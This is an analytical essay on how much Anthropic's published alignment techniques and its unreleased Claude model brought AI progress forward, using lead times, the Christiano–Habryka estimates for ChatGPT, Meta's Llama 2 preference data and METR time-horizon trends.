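When two groups independently publish the same finding within weeks of each other, the gap between their papers is a fair estimate of how long the world would have waited without the earlier one. OpenAI submitted the InstructGPT paper on 4 March 2022, 39 days before Anthropic's RLHF paper, but Askell worked on both, and Huang's method rightly excludes pairs with a shared author. The closest pair for AI feedback is *Constitutional AI* and the rubric graders in OpenAI's GPT-4 report. To use that pair, an estimator would need to know when OpenAI began work on the graders and what its staff had heard about Anthropic's work by then. OpenAI presumably has those records but has not published them.

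Citation data can also hide such pairs. The disruption index, a popular measure of whether a paper has replaced the work it built on, is

D = (f − b) / (f + b + k)

Here f is the number of later papers that cite this paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only the references. Suppose ten later papers cite paper A and none of its references. Then D is 10/10, or 1, the highest possible score. Now suppose another group made the same discovery in paper B, the same ten papers also cite B, and paper A adds a citation to B before publication. Because B is now one of A's references, all ten papers count towards b, and D falls to −1, the lowest possible score. Kim and colleagues examined the ten papers where this index disagreed most with their own measure, and found that each was part of either a simultaneous discovery or a single finding that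 one group published as two papers. AI researchers read and cite one another's preprints, so the index would often treat independent discoveries as follow-up work.

A better design would compare papers that appeared on time with similar papers delayed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the idea, as when American law changed the date on which patent applications became public. In AI, the closest example is Huang's group of 280 papers that ICLR rejected one year and accepted in a later one. Their median score for disruptiveness, on Kim's measure, was 0.758, compared with 0.759 for papers that ICLR had never rejected. But rejection may not have delayed the ideas, since the preprints may already have been online, so the similar scores don't establish that delay does no harm to a paper's influence.

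Papers that disappear after rejection could be more useful. Huang found that 71% of ICLR's 24,900 rejected submissions never reappeared on a preprint server or in another indexed venue. The submissions are public on the conference's website, so a researcher could take a sample of those that disappeared, search for later papers with the same idea, and record how long each took to arrive. This would be close to a direct measurement of lead time. However, a later group may have read the abandoned submission on the website, and authors may give up most readily on weak ideas. The equivalent for Anthropic would be a dated list of results it had chosen not to publish, with the dates on which others published them, and only Anthropic could compile it.

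The last design is to compare what rivals worked on before and after a paper. Huang tried a version of this for all of ICLR. He defined a "topic initiator" as a paper whose topic at least doubled its share of the conference afterwards, and found that the topics of these papers grew 7.55 times as much as the topics of other papers from the same year. The ratio fell to 6.31 after he matched papers by citations and acceptance. These figures can't show that the papers caused the growth, because he selected the papers by the outcome he then measured.

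An estimator could avoid that mistake by choosing *Constitutional AI* in advance and counting papers on AI feedback from OpenAI, Google and others before and after 15 December 2022. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two weeks earlier, and ChatGPT changed what almost everyone in the field worked on. One remedy is to subtract the growth of a comparison topic that ChatGPT should have affected about equally:

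effect = (change in AI feedback's share of papers) − (change in the comparison topic's share)

Suppose that AI feedback went from 1% of a company's papers to 5%, while supervised fine-tuning went from 3% to 6%. The estimated effect would be the difference between the two increases, or one percentage point. Measured as ratios, AI feedback grew fivefold and supervised fine-tuning only twofold, which makes the paper look much more important. Whoever makes the estimate would therefore have to choose the scale and the comparison topic beforehand. Papers and their dates are public, so somebody could do this for published research. Changes at rival companies would show up sooner and more reliably in how they assigned staff and computing power, but those records are private.

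### A worked example: Llama 2 without Anthropic's data

Suppose Anthropic had published its RLHF paper in April 2022 but kept the preference data private, and everything else had stayed the same. How much later would Meta have released Llama 2?

Meta lists the comparisons it gathered for training its reward models:

| Source | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 122,387 | 4.2% |
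| Anthropic, harmlessness | 43,966 | 1.5% |
| Other public datasets | 1,336,459 | 45.8% |
| Meta's own annotators | 1,418,091 | 48.5% |

Anthropic supplied 166,353 comparisons, a little under 6% of the total. They were shorter than average, so they made up only about 2% of the text.

These shares understate the importance of the harmlessness data. Meta sampled from most of the public data, but it put all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons into its safety reward model, along with all of its own safety data. The other public datasets on Meta's list contain summaries, answers to questions, forum posts and synthetic examples, and none were collected to teach a model to avoid harm. Meta could therefore have replaced Anthropic's helpfulness data with other public data from the start, but it would have had to wait for its own annotators to replace the harmlessness data.

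Meta was already paying annotators to produce its own data. It says it used public datasets, including Anthropic's, to "bootstrap" its reward models, or get them working while that data came in. It kept the public datasets afterwards because they did no visible harm and might help the models generalise. That is a weak reason, and it suggests that by the end Meta could have dropped Anthropic's data without much loss.

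Chehbouni and colleagues tested the effect of the harmlessness data when a developer has no other safety data. They trained three small models, once on only the helpfulness comparisons and once on the full dataset. GPT-2 refused 0.08% of unsafe requests when trained on only the helpfulness data and 61% when trained on the full dataset, but its refusals of safe requests also rose, from 0.1% to 34%. The effect would have been much smaller for Meta, which had its own safety data to use instead. The right test would be to retrain Llama 2's safety reward model without Anthropic's 43,966 harmlessness comparisons and measure its accuracy, but Meta's data for that test isn't public, while Anthropic's is.

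Without that test, the time Meta would have needed to replace Anthropic's data gives a rough limit. Anthropic's comparisons equal 11.7% of the number Meta collected itself, so replacing them all at Meta's average pace would have made collection take 11.7% longer. *Llama 2* describes weekly batches. If the whole effort lasted 20 weeks, a figure chosen only for illustration, replacing all of Anthropic's data would have taken a little over two weeks, and replacing only the harmlessness comparisons about four days. Both estimates could be too low, because annotators probably worked more slowly at the beginning, when the borrowed data mattered most. They could also be too high, because Meta might have hired more annotators or might have been waiting for something else anyway.

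At most, this evidence shows that Anthropic's dataset let Meta start training reward models sooner, and that without it Llama 2 would probably have come out no more than a few weeks later. This estimate covers only one dataset and one developer, not the RLHF method, which Meta could have taken entirely from OpenAI.

The dataset may have mattered more to academics, who can seldom afford 44,000 human judgements. It was the first public one built around helpfulness and harmlessness. The closest alternatives that Chehbouni and colleagues could find were BeaverTails, which has more than 300,000 comparisons, and a smaller benchmark. BeaverTails and the benchmark's harmlessness questions both drew on conversations that Anthropic had collected from people trying to provoke its models. Without Anthropic, academics studying harmlessness might have waited a year or more for comparable data, but that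 would mainly have delayed safety research. The academic work most likely to have sped up the industry was on general training algorithms such as DPO, and researchers could have used OpenAI's summaries for that.

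## Turning months of lead time into days of overall speed-up

A technique that arrives a year early brings AI as a whole forward by less than a year, because chips, data, budgets and all the other techniques stay on their own schedules. The field gains only the extra progress it makes from having the technique during that year. To turn a lead time into an overall speed-up, an estimator has to judge how much faster the field moved because of the technique and how much of the gain lasted.

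### An illustrative model

The simplest way to do this is to multiply three numbers:

speed-up = lead time × f × (1 − loss)

Here f is the fraction by which the technique raised the rate of AI progress, and the loss is the part of the early gain that later disappears. Suppose the field makes one unit of progress a day without the technique and 1 + f units with it. If the technique arrives L days early, the field makes f × L extra units before the date when it would have had the technique anyway. From then on, it moves at the same rate in both worlds. At the old pace, the extra units would have taken f × L days. (At the new pace they take slightly less, f × L / (1 + f), which matters only when f is large.)

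The percentages below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Lead time | Rise in the rate of progress (f) | Speed-up before losses | Speed-up if three-quarters is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2% | About 4 days | About 1 day |
| 12 months | 5% | About 18 days | About 5 days |
| 24 months | 10% | About 73 days | About 18 days |

Doubling either the lead time or f doubles the answer, so neither counts for more in the formula. But f matters most in practice because it is the hardest to pin down. Publication dates put some limits on a lead time, whereas a reasonable person could put f for RLHF at a tenth of a percent or at ten percent. Starting from the middle case and changing one input at a time gives these ranges:

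| Input changed | Range tried | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 3 to 24 months | 5 to 37 days |
| f | 0.1% to 10% | Less than half a day to 37 days |
| Loss | 75% to none | 5 to 18 days |

If the lead time is zero, the other inputs don't matter. A short lead time also limits how much a wrong guess about f can change the estimate. For example, if Anthropic's lead on AI feedback was three months, the technique would have had to speed up the whole field by more than 10% to bring AI forward by more than nine days.

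f should measure how much a technique speeds up later work. If RLHF makes a chatbot 5% better, f depends on how much the better chatbot speeds up that work, for instance by earning money that pays for more chips or by helping researchers write code. The 5% itself is easy to mistake for f, but rivals get the same improvement as soon as they adopt RLHF, so the improvement alone gives no permanent gain from starting early.

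### Christiano's estimate of his own effect

In a footnote he later added to his defence of RLHF, Christiano "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He also guessed that he was among the 100 people who had sped AI up most, but not the top ten.

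The model gives much the same answer. Four years is 1,461 days, and 0.2–0.4% of that is three to six days. The four years replace the lead time here because he was estimating how much he raised the rate throughout that period. His two guesses are therefore consistent with each other, but both could still be wrong.

His rank provides a second rough check. If he was 100th, 99 other people each contributed at least as much as he did, so his share can't have been more than 1%, assuming all the shares add up to no more than 100%. If he was 11th, the limit is about 9%. A few tenths of a percent fits under both limits, and a much larger figure would be hard to defend without also moving him up the list. However, the check depends on contributions adding up this way, and Christiano and Habryka had already argued about a similar assumption.

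The footnote covers one person and combines RLHF with language-model training, so it isn't an estimate for RLHF alone. It also isn't an estimate for Anthropic, because the company's founders had different jobs at OpenAI and later did further work at Anthropic.

### What ChatGPT was worth

The most detailed public attempt to quantify such an effect is the 2023 exchange between Habryka and Christiano about ChatGPT. Habryka claimed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment because he thought it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano called the figure unreasonable and asked how much Habryka thought would be invested in AI in 2023.

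Habryka estimated AI investment at $200–500 billion, with about $100 billion going to startups and other new organisations and the rest spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining AI investment so broadly. Relative to that total, $10 billion is an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano said he would probably agree with that.

Another participant thought the base was far too high. If each employee cost $300,000 in salary and $600,000 in equipment, $50 billion per company would pay for about 55,000 people at each big technology company, when each employed only 100,000–200,000 in total. The participant guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion between them. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new organisations gives a base of $150 billion, and the same $10 billion becomes nearly 7% of it. The percentage the two men agreed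 on therefore depended on a disputed base.

They still disagreed about how much sooner the extra money would bring advanced AI. Christiano guessed that a lasting 2–5% increase in investment would bring it forward by one or two weeks, and that a single-year increase would bring it forward by less than a week. If progress were proportional to spending, a one-year increase of that size would bring it forward by 7–18 days, so he was assuming that progress rises less than proportionally with spending. His overall estimate for the ChatGPT release, including effects other than money, was one to four weeks, while Habryka's was 8–16 weeks.

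Part of the gap comes from how directly the money was aimed at advanced AI. Habryka thought that much of the $10 billion would go directly to pursuing human-level general AI, so each dollar would speed it up three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment. He based this on an older guess, which he called random, that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up advanced AI only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on pursuing it directly. If a tenth of ordinary AI investment is direct, an average dollar does 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.19 times as much as a direct one. If all of the ChatGPT money was direct, the multiplier is 1/0.19, or about 5. If a little over half was, it is about 3. Habryka's range therefore holds only if most of the new money went to companies like OpenAI and research groups like Google's, and fairly little went to the many startups that built products on top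 of their models.

Applying his multiplier to Christiano's one or two weeks gives three to ten weeks. Habryka then added race effects to reach 8–16 weeks. He thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made an enormous difference to competition between companies, which can raise the average considerably. For example, a 5% chance of a two-year speed-up adds about five weeks.

Habryka also worried about race effects for reasons that can't be measured in days. He expected Google and Microsoft to be less careful than the labs then in the lead, and thought regulation would be harder with both companies committed to AI. Another participant suggested that regulation could instead become easier, because large companies often welcome rules that they can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't.

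Lead time and overall speed-up differ even more when others would have made the same advance anyway. Christiano thought that people would have found out how good language models had become even without ChatGPT, probably when GPT-4 came out. He suggested asking how much spending ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. Suppose companies spend $1 billion a day on AI, and progress depends on the total spent so far. An extra $10 billion then puts the field ten days ahead permanently. But if companies would have spent that money four months later anyway, the field is ten days ahead for only four months.

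GPT-4 came out 104 days after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have had the same effect on the industry, ChatGPT would have had to raise the rate of progress by 7–37% during those 104 days to produce Christiano's one to four weeks. That is a large increase, but conceivable when Google was reorganising itself around AI. ChatGPT would have had to more than double the rate to produce even the low end of Habryka's range. His high end, 112 days, is longer than the gap, so no increase would have been enough. Habryka's estimate therefore makes sense only if GPT-4 would not have started the same race, or if ChatGPT changed the race permanently.

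| Input | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment | 2–5%, on Habryka's broad definition | 2–5% |
| Effect of each extra dollar | No special multiplier | 3–5 times an ordinary AI dollar |
| Race effects | Some | A small chance of a very large effect |
| Replaceability | A very large correction | Much smaller |
| Speed-up from ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

These figures are for ChatGPT, an OpenAI product, not for Anthropic's research. Whether news of Claude hastened ChatGPT's release is a separate question. The figures also include effects that didn't come from RLHF. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano would credit it with far less, since he thought imitation would have done nearly as well. Estimating the effect of Anthropic's own research would also require multiplying by Anthropic's share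 of the RLHF that OpenAI used, and OpenAI published InstructGPT before Anthropic published any work on RLHF.

### Whether the claims add up to too much

Christiano's broader objection was that giving $10 billion of credit to every event as important as ChatGPT would add up to far more than there was to explain. He listed some other candidates for credit: the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the surprising success of the transformer, the training of Google's large language model PaLM, and OpenAI's decisions about how to release GPT-3. He said that such things together explain 100% of the variance in AI investment, "not 100000%".

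Habryka replied that he thought AI investment could easily differ by 50% from one year to the next, and that about half of this depended on which products succeeded. On his base, that meant $50–125 billion depended on products, and $10 billion was 8–20% of that. This share seemed about right to him for the most successful AI product so far, and he said that even 40% wouldn't be crazy. He separately raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after the bank UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023.

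Christiano then corrected his own objection, in Habryka's favour. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and when causes are independent, it is the variances that add up:

variance of the total = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …

where σ, the standard deviation, is the typical size of each cause's effect. Suppose that investment typically differs from its expected level by $100 billion. The variance is 100², or 10,000. A cause that typically moves investment by $10 billion up or down contributes 10², or 100, so there is room for a hundred such causes. Their effects, added up without regard to direction, come to $1,000 billion, ten times the typical deviation. There is no contradiction in this, because some causes push investment up while others push it down, and most of their effects cancel out.

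Habryka accepted the point and said he had also been getting the math slightly wrong. If his $50–125 billion is a standard deviation, a $10 billion effect is 8–20% of it but explains only 0.6–4% of the variance. His claim was therefore more modest than he had made it sound.

The correction answers the objection that Habryka's figure was impossible, but it doesn't show that the figure was right. It still severely limits larger claims, because a standard deviation of $100 billion leaves room for a hundred independent effects of $10 billion but only four of $50 billion. Anyone who credits ChatGPT, GPT-3 and the founding of OpenAI with $50 billion each has room for only one more effect of that size, and hasn't yet counted Google's.

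These causes are not independent, though. ChatGPT needed a good language model, which needed the transformer and many chips. Removing any one of them would have prevented the product, so their but-for effects add up to several times its value. When Habryka considered chips, he was willing to give their improvement a quarter of the credit for what products explain, but said that this share and ChatGPT's weren't meant to add up to 100%. Shares that do add up to 100% require something like the Shapley value, and the result can't be read as a number of days.

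A difference in outlook lay behind the arithmetic. Christiano said he tends to think fundamentals matter more, while Habryka tends to see events as more contingent and random. If cheaper chips and better models would have drawn in the money within a few months whatever anyone released, almost every individual effect is small. The exchange did not settle whether that is true, and a longer list of $10 billion events wouldn't either.

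### How much of an early gain lasts

Christiano argued that holding back useful techniques only postpones progress. His argument doesn't establish how large the early gain from RLHF was, but it affects how much of that gain survives until AI becomes dangerous. The postponed progress, called an overhang, grows because chips and the underlying models keep improving while the technique is missing. Christiano applied the same reasoning to training costs. A company whose largest training run costs $1 billion has more room for a sudden tenfold increase than one already spending $10 billion, so he preferred a world in which spending had already risen by the time AI became powerful.

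In the model, an overhang is part of the loss. If a missing technique slows the field by 2% for six months, the field falls nearly four days behind. If the overhang then makes the field 1% faster than it otherwise would be for the next six months, the field recovers half of that delay. The loss is 50%, and the technique's lasting speed-up is just under two days. Christiano thought these effects would cancel most of the delay, which means a loss above 50%.

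ChatGPT's success is some evidence for the mechanism. Users and investors had underestimated language models for two years, and money came quickly once a product got their attention. But this also fits Habryka's view that one product started a race, and nobody can observe how fast the industry would have moved if the surprise had come a year later.

One objection is that the catch-up depends on people choosing to rush. A commenter on Christiano's post asked whether it would be better for everyone to agree not to hurry once the gap became visible. An overhang makes faster progress possible, but companies or governments could decline to use it. If they did, less of the original delay would be lost to catch-up. Christiano presumably thought such restraint unlikely, and the spending after ChatGPT supports that view.

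A more serious objection is that early gains may compound. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which better models do more of AI research, which increases the total research effort and so produces better models. The post is about whether this loop will cause runaway progress and doesn't discuss overhangs, but the loop also determines what happens to an early gain.

If AI progress later doubles in pace, the effect on the middle case's 18-day speed-up depends on the cause. If the doubling comes entirely from outside, say from larger budgets, the early gain is a fixed amount of progress that the faster field would cover in nine days, so half the speed-up disappears even without an overhang. If the doubling comes from the models themselves, a field that has better models 18 days sooner also reaches each later stage 18 days sooner, including the stage at which progress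 speeds up. The speed-up then stays at 18 days, and those days contain twice as much progress. The loop is therefore a good reason to expect a smaller loss, but it doesn't by itself add days to the speed-up.

The loop was weak in 2022, when models could do little research, but it is much stronger now. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment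 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Davidson concludes that a shortage of computing power has not yet stopped extra research labour from speeding up progress, but could later. If it does, the pace will again depend mostly on something outside the loop, and early gains will shrink as Christiano expected. For RLHF and AI feedback, it seems defensible to assume that anywhere from none to three-quarters of the early gain is lost. That range changes the answer by a factor of four, much less than the uncertainty about f does.

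### What a few days are worth in 2026

A day's lead also represents more progress than it used to. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon. It times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had horizons of about an hour in March 2025, and now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

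Since 3.6 months is about 110 days, a lead of d days multiplies the horizon by

2^(d / 110)

Before 2024, horizons grew about threefold a year, doubling about every seven and a half months. The same lead therefore covers about twice as many doublings now as it did then.

| Lead | Longer horizon at the pace before 2024 | Longer horizon at the pace of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | About 1% | 2–3% |
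| 18 days | About 6% | About 12% |
| 73 days | About 25% | About 59% |

18 days of progress would raise a model's horizon from 27 hours to about 30, and 73 days would raise it to about 43. This applies to a speed-up from RLHF or Constitutional AI only if the speed-up has lasted from 2022 until now. But if Anthropic finds something today a few months before others would have, each resulting day of speed-up will contain far more progress than a day did in 2022.

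The doubling time seems fairly solid as a description of METR's tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, including tasks that some or all of them failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A change of that size would put the 73-day figure between 52% and 67%. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. But an error that affects every model equally cancels out of the percentages. The reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time too.

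It is less clear what a longer horizon means. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and that the human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who already knows the project. Equal percentage increases in horizon may also not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the doublings at short horizons may have required little progress. Above 30 minutes, where the best models now are, the relationship between task length and difficulty is steadier.

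The acceleration may also be limited to some kinds of work. Epoch AI found it on three measures that mostly concern programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and laboratories have concentrated their training. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If those ratios stayed constant, the table wouldn't change, because the projected and internal horizons would double at the same rate. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than projected from June to October 2026. If AI's usefulness in real research doubles every seven months rather than every 3.6, an 18-day lead is worth about 6% there,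 roughly what it was worth on METR's tasks before 2024.

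## Competition, hiring and withheld work

A lead time measures how much sooner rivals got a technique. But a company can also affect its rivals without publishing anything. They see that its product works, hurry to release their own, and compete with it for engineers, chips and investors. So Anthropic could have had a short lead on every technique and still have sped up the industry by weeks or months. It could also have slowed parts of the industry, since the researchers it hired were no longer available to rivals such as OpenAI.

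### Showing that something works

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 is the usual example of a demonstration that mattered more than the idea behind it. Many had already been trying the approach, but o1 got rivals to invest heavily in it. The commentator who made this argument guessed that advanced AI would arrive five to ten years later if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped work. If only Anthropic stopped, the other two would carry on, so dividing that delay by three would not give Anthropic's share.

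Anthropic's behaviour supports the argument about o1. According to Reuters reporting in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models around late 2024, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. Anthropic already had money and people who knew reinforcement learning well. If even Anthropic waited for a demonstration, counting the laboratories that *could* have built a reasoning model is a poor way to estimate when they would have.

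Google likewise had not released Sparrow as a product when ChatGPT came out. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) describes how Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, changed the company's whole agenda within nine days and ordered a slate of AI products. Google's top lawyer had to persuade the executives who reviewed new technology to abandon their usual caution. *The Race to Dominate A.I.* (Weise and Metz, 2023) quotes an internal email in which a Microsoft executive wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about things that could be fixed later. Amodei told Patel that ChatGPT's launch had been "a starting gun" for Chinese companies too.

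Google learned from ChatGPT that millions of people wanted a chatbot, though it had little to learn about training one. But ChatGPT was OpenAI's product, so an estimate of Anthropic's effect should include reactions to ChatGPT's release only to the extent that Anthropic caused OpenAI to release it when it did.

### Claude and the launch of ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and released it in March 2023. The company said at the time that it had first used the model for safety research, and had begun deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. On a podcast in February 2026, reported by NDTV, Amodei said the company had worried that releasing Claude would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He thought that "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably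 given up the lead in consumer AI as a result.

Soon after Claude's release, people on a safety researchers' forum questioned whether holding it back had achieved much. One participant said that news of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees, and put the chance at only about 30% that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration. Later reporting supports a narrower claim.

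The earliest detailed account is a column by Kevin Roose in The New York Times, which *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reproduces in full. In mid-November 2022, an OpenAI executive told staff to release a chatbot in two weeks. Until then the company had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots for trying it out. Roose's sources said the plan changed because some executives feared that rivals would upstage them with their own chatbots, and thought that releasing an older model early would bring in feedback for improving the new one. Roose did not name the rivals, but in November 2023 Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that rumours of a chatbot from Anthropic had been circulating inside OpenAI.

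Reuters reported in June 2026, citing four people, that OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, and that rumours of Anthropic's project then led Altman to order a chatbot as quickly as possible. Some employees were already working on a "super-assistant", and John Schulman was separately building a chat interface.

Other accounts put less weight on competition. According to a February 2023 Forbes article quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on more specialised tools. It changed its mind in November because those tools had not caught on internally and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had set off a boom in AI. In an interview carried by OODA Loop, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, recalled that the executives spent an entire meeting debating whether to release ChatGPT at all, and that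 Altman strongly supported "just trying it".

These accounts are compatible, because executives can have several reasons for one decision. Together they make it fairly likely that fear of Anthropic affected the date. The journalists relied on anonymous sources, some of whom may have been the same people, and Reuters published when the two companies were openly feuding and both preparing to go public. But Roose reported the fear of rivals within three months of the launch, before anyone knew how the feud would develop. A two-week deadline also looks more like a response to a competitor than a general wish to experiment, although feedback on the old model would have been useful only before GPT-4 was finished.

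The reporting does not support the stronger guess that OpenAI got the idea or the technology for ChatGPT from Claude. OpenAI already had an unreleased chatbot, which it updated, and it had published InstructGPT before Anthropic published any RLHF work. But Anthropic may have changed the launch date. If OpenAI would otherwise have released its chatbot with GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the rumours brought the launch forward by 104 days. If it would have launched by Christmas anyway to get feedback, they brought it forward by a few weeks at most. The difference could also be more than 104 days, if Forbes is right that OpenAI had given up on the chatbot and would otherwise have left it unreleased.

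### Why both stories can be true

Amodei's claim that holding Claude back gained the world a few months and the claim that Claude led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner can both be true, because they compare what happened with different alternatives. Amodei was comparing it with a world in which Anthropic released Claude in 2022, while the people who blame Anthropic for the rush are comparing it with one in which Anthropic had no chatbot for OpenAI to hear about.

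Suppose that Anthropic could have launched Claude at the end of August 2022 (a date chosen only for illustration), and that Claude would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did.

| World | First hugely popular chatbot | Compared with what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Claude when it is ready | End of August 2022 | 3 months earlier |
| What happened | 30 November 2022 | – |
| Anthropic has no chatbot | 14 March 2023 | 3½ months later |

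In this example, Anthropic's restraint delayed the race by three months, but its work on Claude still started the race three and a half months early. Anthropic can fairly be praised for holding back a model it had already trained, but that doesn't settle whether it should have trained the model or whether the company's existence sped up AI.

One participant in the forum discussion ranked a laboratory's options by how much they speed up AI, from least to most: building nothing, building something in complete secrecy, building something that competitors find out about, demonstrating it publicly, and releasing it. Anthropic seems to have intended the second option and ended up with the third. The participant also pointed out that releasing ChatGPT was OpenAI's decision. That matters for blame, but an estimate of when ChatGPT would have been released without Anthropic has to include the rumour's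 effect, regardless of who made the decision.

### How much the pressure was worth

In 2023 a critic of careful AI laboratories guessed that over about nine months Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, mostly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner than it otherwise would have. This is one of the few public estimates of the whole company's effect, and it is far larger than the few days that seem plausible for a single technique on which Anthropic had a short lead.

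The part about GPT-4 has little support, because Roose's sources said that the model was nearly ready in November and that OpenAI already planned to release it in early 2023, which it did. Even if the rumours account for all 104 days of ChatGPT's earlier launch, the critic's figure is right only if nearly every one of those days brought advanced AI a day closer. The person the critic was arguing with called this a big leap. The companies already at the frontier had plenty of money and could work at almost full speed between November and March whether or not the public was excited, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came. Earlier excitement also got policymakers' attention sooner, which could slow AI down if it leads to regulation.

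The critic replied that an earlier product brings in money, chips and talent sooner, and that these gains compound, so 104 days would be a minimum. But GPT-4's launch would have brought most of those gains anyway, and AI was doing too little AI research in 2022 for an early gain to grow much by itself.

Christiano estimated that ChatGPT sped up AI as a whole by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. If there is an even chance that the rumours brought the launch forward from March to November, and otherwise they had no effect, Anthropic's expected contribution is roughly half of those figures, or between half a week and eight weeks. The even chance is a judgement, and the doubts about the two estimates also apply to this range. Most of the range is still above the few days of speedup that a short lead on RLHF or AI feedback would give.

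The two sides in that exchange disagreed more broadly about the phrase "others would have done it anyway". The critic distrusted it because it assumes too much certainty about the counterfactual and leaves out second-order effects. For example, one more serious competitor shows investors that competing with the leader is possible, which encourages further competitors. These effects are hard to calculate beforehand but sometimes visible afterwards. The other side agreed about the direction of the effect but thought it was small in a field with many players. The critic replied that in mid-2023 hardly any other players were at the level of OpenAI and Anthropic, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have relaxed.

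The critic's point about numbers seems right for 2022 and 2023, but it gets weaker as more companies enter the field. A second company can change the leader's plans a great deal, while a sixth adds little to the pressure from the other four. The 2022 figure therefore can't be applied unchanged to later years.

Anthropic could still influence OpenAI later on. Reuters reports that after Anthropic released a powerful update to its programming tool, Claude Code, in late 2025, OpenAI put more resources into its own tool, Codex. This is probably the clearest case of Anthropic redirecting a rival, and it came from a product release rather than a published technique. It is harder to say how much it sped anything up, since OpenAI took at least some of those resources from other work. The speed of a rival's response is also a poor guide. In February 2026, OpenAI released an updated Codex model less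 than an hour after a release from Anthropic, according to Tech Brew (2026). Training a model takes much longer than an hour, so the short gap shows at most that the companies time their announcements against each other.

### What Anthropic doesn't publish

In a 2023 statement, Anthropic divided its research into three kinds. "Capabilities" research makes models better at tasks in general, and includes work on efficiency and reinforcement learning algorithms. "Alignment capabilities" research develops methods for training models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" tests whether those methods work. The company said it generally did not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating what its best models could do.

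This policy makes sense as a safety measure only if publication would speed others up. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that others would soon have found Anthropic's techniques anyway. Secrecy achieves almost nothing if rivals are always about to make the same discovery, so anyone who thinks it slows them down should also accept that the papers Anthropic did publish may have sped them up. Someone could hold both views by arguing that the unpublished work is more original than RLHF or Constitutional AI, or that secrecy is a worthwhile precaution even if it may do little. A company certainly gives up little by taking that precaution, since it already has commercial reasons to keep its best methods from competitors.

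Secrecy also works better for discoveries that depend on a clever trick, because rivals who hear of the success still have to find the trick. But a participant in the forum discussion observed that knowing something is possible is often most of the secret. If the method is obvious and nobody has paid to try it, a rumour of success is enough to start rivals off, as it apparently was with Claude.

RLHF and Constitutional AI fell outside the policy because Anthropic classified both by purpose, as alignment capabilities. Some of this work would be classified differently by effect, since Bai and colleagues told rivals that RLHF need not damage a large model's other abilities, and AI feedback made training data much cheaper. Both papers came out before the 2023 statement, which does not say when the policy began. Anthropic knew that people disputed the classification of RLHF and answered that it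 "really" was safety research. It argued partly that techniques which make models both safer and more valuable may encourage other developers to invest in safety. Amodei likewise told Patel that part of the plan was "to make other organizations more like us". Anthropic published these methods partly so that rivals would use them, so it can't count their adoption as a benefit while treating the effect of that adoption on the pace of AI as zero.

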